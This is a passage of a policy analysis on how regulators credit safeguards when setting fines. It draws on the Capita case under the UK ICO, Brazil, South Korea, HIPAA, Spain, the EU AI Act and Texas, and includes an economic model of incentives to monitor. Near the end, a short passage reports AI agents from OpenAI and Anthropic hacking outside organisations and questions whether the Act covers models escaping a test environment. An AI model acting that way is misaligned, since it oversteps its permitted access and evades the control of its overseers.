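Some of these safeguards produced evidence against Capita. Penetration testers had reported in August 2022, and again in January and February 2023, that administrators could log in to ordinary servers, where a hacker could steal their credentials. Capita fixed this in one business unit on 22 March 2023, the day the hacker got in, but the problem was still open in another unit. The ICO concluded that Capita knew or should have known about the risk across its network and had apparently decided to accept it.

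Capita said that its one-hour target was deliberately ambitious and only for internal use. The ICO replied that the target showed how important Capita considered a fast response. The ICO did not need the target to find fault with a 58-hour delay, and it found that a response within four hours would probably have prevented the theft. Still, if an AI company's policy is to review every flagged conversation within an hour and it meets that deadline for only a quarter of them, it should expect a regulator to cite that policy against it.

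Senior managers also knew that Capita's operations centre was performing badly. They had received a proposal for more funding in September 2022, and the company approved it in January 2023. The ICO treated the managers' knowledge as evidence of negligence and gave no credit for improvements planned before the attack, because they had not reduced the harm. A company in the same position would need a temporary measure, such as borrowed staff, until the permanent one was in place.

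### How £70 million became £14 million

The ICO fined two Capita companies. Capita plc, the parent, was the controller for some of the data and could face a fine of up to 4 percent of the group's turnover, or £96.9 million. Its subsidiary, Capita Pension Solutions, was a processor and could face a fine of up to 2 percent, or £48.4 million. The ICO set the starting amounts at 40 percent of the maximum for the parent and 65 percent for the subsidiary.

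| Stage | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | £38,745,600 | £31,480,800 | £70,226,400 |
| 20% off for help to victims, contact with authorities and admission of liability | −£7,749,120 | −£6,296,160 | −£14,045,280 |
| 5% added for the parent's responsibility | +£1,937,280 | None | +£1,937,280 |
| About 65% off for proportionality | −£21,433,760 | −£16,384,640 | −£37,818,400 |
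| Settlement | −£3,500,000 | −£2,800,000 | −£6,300,000 |
| Final fine | £8,000,000 | £6,000,000 | £14,000,000 |

This calculation starts above the proposed £45 million and ends below it, but £45 million is not one of its stages. The £6.3 million reduction for settlement is therefore the only part of the cut from £45 million to £14 million that can be attributed to a specific cause.

None of the reductions in the table was for security that Capita had before the attack. Capita argued that the ICO had overlooked several of its technical controls and set the starting amount too high. The ICO answered that the hacker had got around them. It even counted the subsidiary's contracts against the subsidiary, which had promised clients appropriate security in them and, the ICO found, failed to provide it.

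Capita objected that the 5 percent increase treated the breach itself as an aggravating factor. The ICO replied that it had increased the parent's fine because the parent set the security measures for the whole group. It did not increase the subsidiary's fine, although the subsidiary had relied on the same weak measures. This is a reasonable way to apply the factor, because the increase depended on a fact that did not follow automatically from the infringement.

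The ICO also distinguished between kinds of repair. It gave credit for measures beyond the usual response: monitoring the dark web for stolen data, a call centre, and a year of free credit monitoring, which 269,032 people had activated by May 2024. It treated restoring systems, sending the legally required warnings and improving the network as neutral. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists the network improvements among the mitigating factors considered, but they did not lower the fine at this stage.

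Capita reported the breach about 14 hours after the hacker deployed the ransomware, well within the 72-hour limit. It asked for credit, arguing that companies would otherwise wait until the last moment. The ICO refused because the law already requires companies to report without undue delay.

Admitting liability helped Capita more. The ICO first proposed a 10 percent reduction for mitigating factors, then doubled it after Capita's response, partly because Capita had admitted the infringements. The ICO added that an earlier admission would probably have earned a larger reduction. The admission also contributed to the 65 percent cut for proportionality and formed part of the settlement, so it helped Capita at three stages. A missing safeguard can similarly count against a company at several stages.

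The ICO gave other reasons for the 65 percent cut. It was fining two companies in one group over essentially the same facts, and Capita had falling revenue and thin profit margins. The ICO also has a legal duty to consider economic growth. It put no figure on any of these reasons, so the effect of Capita's finances is unknown. The company did not meet the much stricter test for financial hardship, which resembles the EDPB's.

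### Which conduct earned more

The largest reductions had little to do with safeguards or repairs. At Advanced, the adjustment for turnover and the part of the business involved accounted for 38 percent of the total reduction. At Capita, the proportionality check reduced the fine by more than all the other steps combined.

Among the things a company can control, settlement and conduct after the attack reduced fines more than existing security did. Settlement accounted for 26 percent of Advanced's reduction and repairs and reporting for 23 percent, while existing security was one of the factors behind the remaining 14 percent. Capita saved £6.3 million by settling, and part of a £14 million reduction was for helping victims. It received no reduction for its earlier controls.

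The settlement discount was 20 percent for Advanced and about 31 percent for Capita. The ICO did not explain the difference, and both figures were set by voluntary agreement, so future companies cannot count on either. The discount also rewards saving the ICO time and avoiding an appeal, so a company that had neglected its security for years could get it as easily as one that had made a single mistake.

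However, the tables may understate the value of good security, because safeguards that limit an attack can lower the starting amount. The parent started at 40 percent, 25 points lower than the subsidiary. An important difference was that the hacker took data about 213,887 people from the parent as controller, and about 5.7 million from the subsidiary as processor. If the subsidiary had also started at 40 percent, the same later reductions would have left a fine of about £5.4 million before settlement instead of £8.8 million. That £3.4 million difference is more than the £2.8 million the subsidiary saved by settling. The number of people would not explain all of it, since the ICO also pointed to the sensitivity of the pension data and the broken contracts.

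A prompt response to the alert would have been worth far more. According to the ICO, isolating the computer in time would probably have confined the attack to that one device. Capita's defences would still have been weak, but the company would have had no stolen data to report, so the ICO might never have investigated them.

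## Laws that promise credit for safeguards in advance

The British notices set the credit for repairs and safeguards only after the event. Laws in Brazil, South Korea and the United States provide in advance that certain safeguards can lower a fine. Brazil's rules fix a percentage, South Korea's law leaves the size of the reduction to a decree, and the American law on health data gives no figure. The EU's AI Act promises less. It repeats the GDPR's wording on responsibility, and commitments that builders of general-purpose models make under a code of practice can be considered when a fine is set.

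### Brazil's fixed percentages

In February 2023 Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD (2023), issued a regulation on calculating fines. The authority first sets a base amount from the seriousness of the infringement, the degree of damage and the company's revenue in the relevant line of business. It then adds and subtracts fixed percentages.

| Conduct | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Ending the infringement before the authority opens a preliminary inquiry | 75% |
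| Ending it after the inquiry opens but before formal proceedings | 50% |
| Ending it during formal proceedings, before the first decision | 30% |
| Having a governance programme, or internal procedures that limit harm, by the first decision | 20% |
| Reversing or limiting the harm before any inquiry or proceedings | 20% |
| Reversing or limiting it after the inquiry opens but before formal proceedings | 10% |
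| Cooperation or good faith | 5% |

The company must prove that it meets each condition. It gets no credit for stopping or repairing the harm only because an authority or court ordered it to.

Suppose an AI company left its users' conversations exposed and the base amount of the fine is R$1 million. After the inquiry opens but before formal proceedings begin, the company closes the leak and gets the copies deleted, and it cooperates throughout. The reductions add up to 65 percent, so the fine is R$350,000. With a governance programme, they add up to 85 percent and the fine is R$150,000. If the company also gives up its right to appeal and pays within 20 working days, it gets 25 percent off that amount and pays R$112,500.

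The largest reductions in the table add up to 120 percent, so the regulation sets a floor. The fine cannot fall below a set minimum or, if the authority can estimate what the company gained or hoped to gain, below twice that gain. If the AI company had gained R$300,000, its fine would be R$600,000 with or without the programme. The regulation also caps the fine at 2 percent of the group's Brazilian revenue or R$50 million (roughly €8 million), and the authority applies this cap after the reductions. A company with a base amount of R$80 million and no other adjustments would pay R$50 million with or without a programme, because the 20 percent reduction would only lower the amount to R$64 million.

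A company can earn the 20 percent reduction by having internal rules and processes that ensure broad compliance with the law, or by showing that it has repeatedly used procedures capable of minimising harm. The weakness is that the programme only has to be in place by the first decision, so a company that had none when the harm occurred can introduce one during the proceedings and get the same reduction as a company that had run one for years. The EDPB would normally give neither company credit.

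Each time a company fails to carry out a corrective measure ordered by the authority, 30 percent is added to the fine, which is more than a governance programme takes off.

The authority has imposed few fines on companies. The first, in July 2023, was R$14,400 against Telekall, a small telemarketing business. It is unclear whether the authority has ever granted the 20 percent reduction for a governance programme. It may also depart from the whole method if the result would be disproportionate and it gives reasons, so these percentages are not fully guaranteed.

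### South Korea's credit for spending

According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act exempts a company from the fine for a data breach if the company shows that it had taken every security measure the law requires. Otherwise, the Personal Information Protection Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its total revenue.

The 3 percent used to apply only to revenue related to the violation. It now applies to total revenue, less whatever is unrelated. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the Commission has interpreted "unrelated" narrowly, which has pushed fines up. In August 2025 the Commission fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a breach that affected some 23 million subscribers, and criticised the limited authority of the company's chief privacy officer. Shin & Kim (2026), a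 Korean law firm, reports that a decree changed the revenue calculation again from 19 May 2026, strengthening it.

A much higher maximum followed. In force since 11 September 2026, it allows fines of up to 10 percent of total revenue in three situations, which Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* lists:

- a repeat violation within three years, committed intentionally or through gross negligence;
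- a violation affecting at least 10 million people, committed in the same way;
- a data breach that results from disobeying a corrective order.

The SK Telecom breach was well over the 10 million threshold, so a similar breach today could be subject to the higher maximum fine if the Commission found gross negligence.

The same amendment introduced credit for investment in data protection budgets, staff, facilities and equipment. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the credit is compulsory. Chambers writes that the law requires a reduction if the company meets the conditions in the enforcement decree, while Hogan Lovells' *South Korea considers updates to data and cyber laws* says that fines "may be reduced" if the company demonstrates substantial investment. If the reduction is compulsory, a company could demand it in court. The law does not set the size of the reduction. Even if halved,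 a fine at the new maximum would be 5 percent of the company's revenue, more than the old maximum.

Asia Business Daily's *Personal Data Breach Fines Up to 10% of Revenue* presents the two changes as parts of one plan that the Commission announced in May 2026 to shift its work towards prevention. *South Korea overhauls PIPA and ties fines to CEO accountability* (Min, 2026) attributes the increase to the regulator's view that fines change companies' behaviour only when they are large enough to matter. The rules are too recent to have been applied much, and it is not clear that any company has received the investment credit.

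The Act also tells the Commission (PIPC) to consider whether a company holds a data protection certificate. The main one, ISMS-P, covers the management of both information security and personal data. Its reputation has suffered because several certified companies had large breaches. The PIPC published notices about an overhaul of the certification schemes in December 2025 and a meeting on withdrawing certificates in January 2026. From July 2027 the certificate will be compulsory for some organisations, according to GRC Report's *South Korea Tightens Privacy Rules with Tougher Penalties & New Executive Accountability* (2026). Giving those organisations credit for holding it would reward them for obeying the law, which the EDPB refuses to do.

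### Twelve months of security in American health care

The federal law HIPAA requires American hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to protect patients' electronic records. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US health department, enforces it. A hospital that uses AI to transcribe consultations, for example, must secure the transcripts.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, the department may lower the fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. The practices include standards developed under the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cybersecurity approaches for health care, and other programmes recognised in federal regulations. The organisation chooses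 which to follow.

The law sets no percentage reduction, and "shall consider" does not oblige the department to reduce a fine at all. But the department cannot increase a fine because an organisation did not follow these practices. This is close to the reverse of the EDPB's approach, under which weak safeguards often raise a fine and good ones seldom lower it. A hospital that breaks HIPAA's own security rule can still be fined for that.

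The organisation has to show that it follows the practices, and a written policy is not enough. HIPAA Guide's *OCR Issues Guidance on HITECH Recognized Security Practices* explains that the practices must be in use across the whole organisation, continuously, for the 12 months. Advanced, the British software supplier, would have struggled to meet this test, because it scanned its corporate network for weaknesses but not its health network.

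The law does not specify when the 12-month period ends. If the department counts back from the date of the breach, a hospital earns credit only for practices it already had in place. If the department counts back from the date of its decision, a hospital that adopted the practices a week after the breach could qualify if the investigation lasted more than a year. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, since the second would reward repairs as if they were prevention.

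By August 2021 the regulator was already asking about recognized security practices in investigations and audits, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). In April 2022 it asked the industry how organisations were applying them, to inform possible rules (Mintz, *OCR RFI*, 2022), and that October it released an explanatory video (Troutman Pepper, 2022). But it does not appear to have announced how much it reduced any fine for these practices, so nearly six years after the law took effect a hospital still cannot estimate what the credit is worth.

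### Spain's discounts for not fighting

Spain also promises reductions in advance, but for admitting responsibility and for paying before the final decision, rather than for safeguards. Article 85 of its general law on administrative procedure, Law 39/2015, gives a company at least 20 percent off the proposed fine for each. The company can combine the two reductions, and must give up any administrative appeal to receive them.

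A company can easily prove that it qualifies for a discount, because it only has to sign an admission or make a payment. Mercadona saved €630,000 on its facial recognition fine by using the payment discount, and would have saved €1.26 million with both discounts.

The discounts save the authority time, and people may benefit if a company that admits an infringement also corrects it sooner. But a company that ignored every warning gets the same 40 percent discount as one with an excellent programme and a single fault. That discount is also twice what Brazil offers for a governance programme. A Spanish company that contests its fine to argue that its safeguards went "above and beyond" gives up a guaranteed discount for a credit that the authority rarely grants.

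### The AI Act repeats the GDPR's wording

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, whether or not they use personal data, so it could cover harms that data protection law misses. Article 99 sets the fines for most companies, Article 100 for EU institutions, and Article 101 for developers of general-purpose models.

Article 99(7) of the AI Act lists the factors that an authority should consider in deciding whether to fine and how much. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current text, in which point (g) is the company's degree of responsibility, "taking into account the technical and organisational measures implemented by it". The GDPR uses almost the same words but adds "pursuant to Articles 25 and 32", the articles on data protection by design and security. Because the AI Act has no such limit, a lender that voluntarily had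 a person check every automated refusal could rely on point (g) without first arguing that human review is part of a system's design.

Several other factors also have counterparts in the GDPR, including intent or negligence, cooperation, and efforts to reduce the harm people suffered. Two of them can help a company that breaks both laws at once, because the authority should consider whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. Unlike the GDPR, Article 99(7) does not mention codes of conduct or certificates, though an authority could still consider them under its general heading for other mitigating circumstances.

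Article 100, as reproduced by Better Regulation, allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine EU institutions. It also refers to the degree of responsibility and the measures taken. The maximum fines are small, at €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other infringements.

Neither article explains what counts as a good enough measure, or whether measures the Act already requires can earn credit. An authority used to the GDPR might well apply the EDPB's view that compliance is the norm. The wording doesn't require this, and because it doesn't refer to compulsory articles, companies have a slightly better argument for credit than they do under the GDPR.

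### Credit for signing a code of practice

The European Commission's *Article 101* differs in not mentioning technical and organisational measures. It allows the Commission to fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for infringing the Act intentionally or negligently. This fault requirement is explicit, whereas the Court of Justice had to read one into the GDPR. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the developer made in a relevant code of practice or offered when the Commission asked for safety measures.

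The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that does not sign can comply in another way but will have to explain how. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, notes that developers that do not sign may receive more requests for information. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and their adherence may be a mitigating factor in a fine.

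The promise is vague. According to PYMNTS, the guidelines state that signing creates no presumption that a developer complies with the Act, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "may favourably take into account" its commitments. Article 101 does not say whether the commitments should raise or lower a fine. If a developer promised to report serious incidents quickly and then hid one, the Commission could reasonably treat the broken promise as a reason to raise the fine.

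Even so, the code departs from the EDPB's principle. Much of it describes ways to meet duties that the Act already imposes, so a reduction for following it would reward a developer for doing what the law requires. The justification is probably practical, since the duties are broad and new, and compliance is easier to check under a common code than when every company takes its own approach.

A company that builds both a model and a chatbot on top of it falls under two sets of factors for fines. Since the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and it fines those providers under Article 99. The company would point to its commitments under the code for an infringement concerning the model, and to its technical and organisational measures for one concerning the chatbot.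 If the same weak filter caused both infringements, the same evidence could count differently in each case.

The amendments also let the AI Office end a case about an AI system without a fine. A company under investigation can propose commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and take no further action. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

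### Which fines are possible in December 2026

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The table shows the maximum fines for large companies, to which the higher of the two figures applies. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, except under the rules on general-purpose models, where the higher figure applies to companies of every size.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Application |
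|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Already apply, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | €15 million or 3% | Since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Fines possible since 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
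| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | €15 million or 3% | From 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% | From 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the postponements, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. Because of the postponement, the GDPR will remain the main basis for another year for fines in cases such as the credit card refusals in Hamburg or the management of Foodinho's riders. The AI Act's duty to have competent people oversee the systems involved will not lead to fines before then.

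Safeguards decide whether there is an infringement at all under the two new bans, which cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system is not meant to produce such material breaks the ban only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. Examples in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

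An image generator with 5 million users might produce a few banned images despite such measures. If the provider can show that it keeps its filters up to date, tests them against known tricks and closes gaps when users report them, it may have committed no infringement. This could spare it a fine of up to 7 percent of turnover, while a mitigating factor would probably save it far less. A company that sells an app for "undressing" people in photographs cannot use this defence, because the images are the app's purpose.

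The European Commission has adopted rules on how it conducts cases against model developers, but no method for calculating fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) covers access to the file and time limits, and gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and submit evidence. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers that want credit for their safeguards should have the evidence ready, since three weeks is little time to reconstruct years of testing.

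Draft rules for the AI Office's cases on AI systems followed in October. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fining, up to a total of ten years. If the draft becomes law, a company would be wise to keep its safety records for the full ten years.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act by early December 2026. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The first serious enforcement test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape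 from a testing environment.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to make full use of the Commission's powers, including fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises both developments. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so a fine against either would be the first evidence of how much signing counts in the Commission's decisions. The Commission's questions about later changes also suggest that it will consider repairs made after an incident, although Article 101 does not list them as a factor.

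### Texas makes testing a defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, goes further than reducing fines. It bans a few uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. A violation that the company cannot correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

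A company is not liable if it discovered the violation itself through means such as feedback from others, its own testing (including attempts to make the system misbehave), or an internal review. Discovery through internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework therefore protects a company only if its internal review found the problem, although summaries often present it as a defence in its own right.

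The Texas defence partly solves a problem with GDPR fines, where a test report that records an unfixed weakness can prove that a company knew about it. In Texas, the same report can protect the company that commissioned it. However, the defence depends on how the company found the violation and does not itself require a fix, though the 60-day period puts some pressure on the company to make one.

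The defence probably matters less than it seems, because the main bans apply only to intentional conduct. A company that caused harm through carelessness would usually not have broken them. A company might need the defence if, for example, one team deliberately built a discriminatory filter and another team discovered it. No reported court decision appears to have applied the defence yet.

### Certainty for companies and the risk of rewarding paperwork

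A credit fixed in advance has an advantage over the EDPB's method because companies can predict it. A Brazilian company can calculate that a governance programme would take R$200,000 off a base amount of R$1 million, show the figure to its board, and challenge the authority in court if it refuses the reduction. A company in France or Italy knows only that exceptional safeguards might reduce its fine. Companies are also treated more equally under fixed percentages, because two officials cannot value the same programme differently.

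The drawback is that legislators have to tie the credit to something an authority can verify, and the easiest things to verify are certificates, budgets and written programmes. Capita ran many penetration tests and had its own security operations centre, so it could have produced evidence of investment, yet it took 58 hours to isolate an infected computer. The ICO gave Capita no credit for its existing controls, but a credit for spending like South Korea's might have applied, depending on how the decree defines the conditions.

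A fixed percentage reduction is also worth more to a large company than to a small one with the same programme. A 20 percent reduction in the Dutch authority's €824.99 million fine against Uber would have been about €165 million, probably far more than such a programme costs. Brazil avoids this problem mainly because its ceiling on fines is low. An EU law with the same percentage would need a cap on the credit or a much stricter test for the largest companies.

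A strict test can make up for much of the weakness of paperwork. American law requires practices to have operated everywhere for a full year, which excludes a manual bought after the breach, though Brazil's rules might accept one. But the American law does not specify the amount of credit, so a company must meet a demanding test without knowing the reward. A legislator could combine Brazil's fixed percentage with the American test.

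Such a law would still need to require a link between the safeguard and the harm, which these credits do not. Under Brazil's rules, an AI company that leaked its chat logs could get a 20 percent reduction in its fine for a governance programme that never covered those logs. The EU's new bans on intimate images and abuse material do require this link, because the safeguards have to prevent the output that the law prohibits. This is harder to assess than counting certificates, and companies will not know exactly where the line is until an authority or a court draws it. But it is the right test, and it could decide the size of a fine as well as whether there is one.

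## What this does to the incentive to invest in safeguards

A company can plan around Brazil's fixed credit more easily than around the EDPB's vague one, but neither will change its safety budget much if the company thinks a fine is unlikely. Considering fines alone, a safeguard is worth buying when it costs less than it saves. In a simple model, most of the saving comes from breaking the law less often, and only a little comes from credit. Credit matters more for testing and monitoring, which can reveal a company's infringements. Fines are also only one of the costs a company faces when its AI system harms people.

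### A simple model

The AI company in the earlier worked example left users' conversations open to employees who had no need to read them. Before that happened, it could have paid for access controls. An expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and the controls would have reduced the company's expected fines each year by

q × F × [p0(1 + a) − p1(1 − m)]

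| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fine before any adjustment for safeguards | €1.8 million |
| p0 | Chance of an infringement in a year without the safeguards | 20% |
| p1 | Chance of an infringement in a year with them | 10% |
| q | Chance that an authority fines the company for an infringement | 10% |
| a | Increase in the fine for missing safeguards | 20% |
| m | Credit for having safeguards | 0 or 20% |

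These numbers are illustrative. F is the starting amount from the worked example, and the rest are guesses.

Without the controls, the company's expected fine is €43,200 a year. With them it is €18,000 if the authority gives no credit, so the company saves €25,200. A 20 percent credit raises the saving to €28,800. The credit adds just €3,600 because the company benefits only if it breaks the law despite its safeguards and is then fined. Better safeguards make the credit worth even less. If the controls cut the chance of an infringement to 2 percent, the same credit would be worth €720 a year.

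Credit for late repairs weakens the incentive to invest in safeguards early. Suppose a company without safeguards can take 20 points off its fine by repairing the damage after the regulator steps in, roughly what the ICO allowed Advanced and Capita. This cancels the 20 percent increase. With no credit for safeguards, the saving from acting early then falls from €25,200 to €18,000. If the careful company also earns the 20 points by repairing whatever went wrong, the saving is €21,600. Regulators may still think the credit for late repairs is justified, since the people already harmed need the repair.

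The chance of a fine has a much larger effect than any of these adjustments.

| Chance of a fine per infringement (q) | Saving without credit | Saving with 20% credit | Saving if only late repairs earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €2,520 | €2,880 | €1,800 |
| 10% | €25,200 | €28,800 | €18,000 |
| 30% | €75,600 | €86,400 | €54,000 |
| 50% | €126,000 | €144,000 | €90,000 |
| 100% | €252,000 | €288,000 | €180,000 |

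Controls that cost €50,000 a year pay for themselves through lower fines only if q is at least 20 percent, or about 17 percent with the credit. An authority that raised q from 10 to 12 percent would add €5,040 to the saving, more than the credit adds.

For an ordinary business, q is probably far below 10 percent. European authorities issued 2,161 GDPR fines in 2025, less than one for every 10,000 of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025), which compares penalty rates under the GDPR, HIPAA and the payment card industry's security standard, notes that such a count overstates the GDPR's rate because the law also covers organisations outside the EU. Nobody knows how many businesses break the GDPR each year. If one in ten did, q would be about 0.07 percent, and the controls would save about €180 a year in fines.

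A well-known AI company is much more likely to be investigated than a garden centre with a chatbot. The Garante opened its ChatGPT inquiry after press reports, and a chatbot with millions of users will attract far more complaints.

A company may also expect to pay less than the fine an authority announces. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*, big technology firms had paid only €20 million, about half a percent, of more than €4 billion in Irish fines, and appeals can last for years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying a €1.8 million fine in five years is equivalent to paying about €1.4 million today. The largest fines concern transfers abroad and advertising consent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the headline totals are also a poor guide to fines over security or oversight.

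### Why a company might prefer not to look

The model assumes that safeguards leave q unchanged. This is reasonable for encryption or access controls, which prevent infringements without making the remaining ones easier for an authority to find, but less reasonable for monitoring, testing and internal investigations.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes could discourage them from looking for those crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument and gave a numerical example. If a firm does not monitor its employees, five of them break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of detection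 rises to one in two, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring.

The firm is therefore better off not monitoring, no matter how large the fine is. Doubling the fine doubles the expected cost whether or not the firm monitors, and makes monitoring an even worse choice.

Monitoring makes detection more likely because it creates evidence. The government can demand a company's records, and employees who learn of a violation may report it. Arlen and Kraakman describe how investigators used securities firms' own recordings of traders' telephone calls against them.

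The same thing can happen to the AI company. Suppose it reviews logs of who opened users' conversations, and this halves the chance of an infringement but raises q from 10 to 25 percent. Its expected fine rises from €43,200 to €45,000, so monitoring costs it €1,800 a year in fines alone. With a 20 percent credit, its expected fine would be €36,000, which is €7,200 less than without monitoring.

The theory was written for employees who break the law on purpose, and it relies partly on their fear of getting caught. Arlen and Kraakman say it also applies, with some changes, to unintentional wrongs. A fault in a chatbot is different because there is nobody to deter. Testing prevents harm only if the company fixes what it finds, and a company that fixes everything leaves little for a regulator to discover. The problem remains for faults the company knows about but has not yet fixed, like the five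 weaknesses in the earlier example of a chatbot tested before launch.

A company that doesn't look for problems also takes a risk under the GDPR, because Article 32 requires regular testing. But this matters only if an authority checks, and authorities seldom investigate a company with no visible problem.

### How credit can restore the incentive

One solution is to fine a company only if it failed to monitor properly. Arlen and Kraakman find that this rule removes the penalty for monitoring, but also that a company that monitors well no longer pays for the harm its business still causes. It can therefore sell a risky product too cheaply and too widely.

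They prefer a "composite" system, with a high default fine and a lower one for companies that monitor, investigate and report their own violations. Even the lower fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. For example, if an infringement causes €500,000 of harm and authorities catch one in ten such infringements, the careful company should pay €5 million when caught, and the careless company should pay more. On this view, the credit should be deducted from a fine large enough to make up for the infringements that nobody detects. In the AI company's case, where q is 10 percent, a fine of €1.8 million covers only €180,000 of harm.

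The more monitoring raises the chance of detection, the larger the credit has to be. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, the firm expects 1.5 fines with monitoring and one without, so the credit has to exceed a third before monitoring saves anything. A 20 percent credit, like Brazil's for a governance programme, would leave the firm with the equivalent of 1.2 fines if it monitored, so it still wouldn't. American sentencing rules have reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the rules did not give companies adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

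The incentive to invest in safeguards depends on the gap between the careful company's fine and the careless one's. A regulator can widen this gap by raising the careless company's fine or by lowering the careful company's. In the log review example, increasing the fine for missing safeguards by 25 percent instead of 20 percent would be just enough to cancel the €1,800 loss. The EDPB's method could therefore create much of the incentive without giving credit for safeguards, provided that authorities raise fines for missing safeguards predictably. Authorities currently do not publish the size of most increases.

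Credit can also make a company's internal threats more believable. An employee tempted to read strangers' conversations may doubt that anyone reviews the access logs. The employee has more reason to expect reviews if the company would lose a large fine reduction by neglecting them.

None of this works unless the regulator can recognise good monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman accept that companies will monitor too little if the standard is too low and too much if it is too high, but they argue that a badly defined duty to monitor would still produce some monitoring, whereas liability without such a duty may produce none.

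### The risk of cosmetic compliance

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) doubted that regulators could tell good compliance programmes from bad ones. American law reduced or removed the liability of companies with "effective" internal compliance structures in many fields, including employment discrimination and securities. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduced misconduct and growing evidence that they did not. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and courts have trouble judging its real effect afterwards.

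Krawiec expected that companies that profit from breaking the law could lower their penalties with a programme that changes nothing, and that honest companies would have to pay for expensive extra procedures to avoid looking careless.

In the model, a cosmetic programme can distort the incentive to invest in real safeguards. Suppose the AI company writes policies that leave the chance of an infringement at 20 percent, but the authority accepts them and gives a 20 percent credit instead of a 20 percent increase. The expected fine drops from €43,200 to €28,800, saving the company €14,400 a year without making its users any safer. If the company then introduces real access controls, its expected fine falls to €14,400. That saves only another €14,400, compared with €25,200 if the authority gave no credit and recognised that the policies were ineffective.

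This is a serious objection to credit for written programmes, but it is weaker where a regulator can measure what a safeguard did. The ICO had timestamps for Capita's alerts and could show that the company took 58 hours to isolate a computer, and the Garante tested Replika's age checks itself. Logs like Capita's are much better evidence than the ethics codes and training courses that Krawiec mainly considered. Krawiec's conclusions also rest on research from more than twenty years ago, in fields where success is hard to observe.

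The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, although Krawiec lists Arlen and Kraakman among the supporters of credit. Credit is most useful for measures that expose a company's own infringements, and an authority can usually verify that a company found and reported a problem before anyone else did. Texas ties its defence to this kind of discovery. An AI company whose log review caught the intruding employee has a much stronger case for credit than one that presents a 200-page governance manual.

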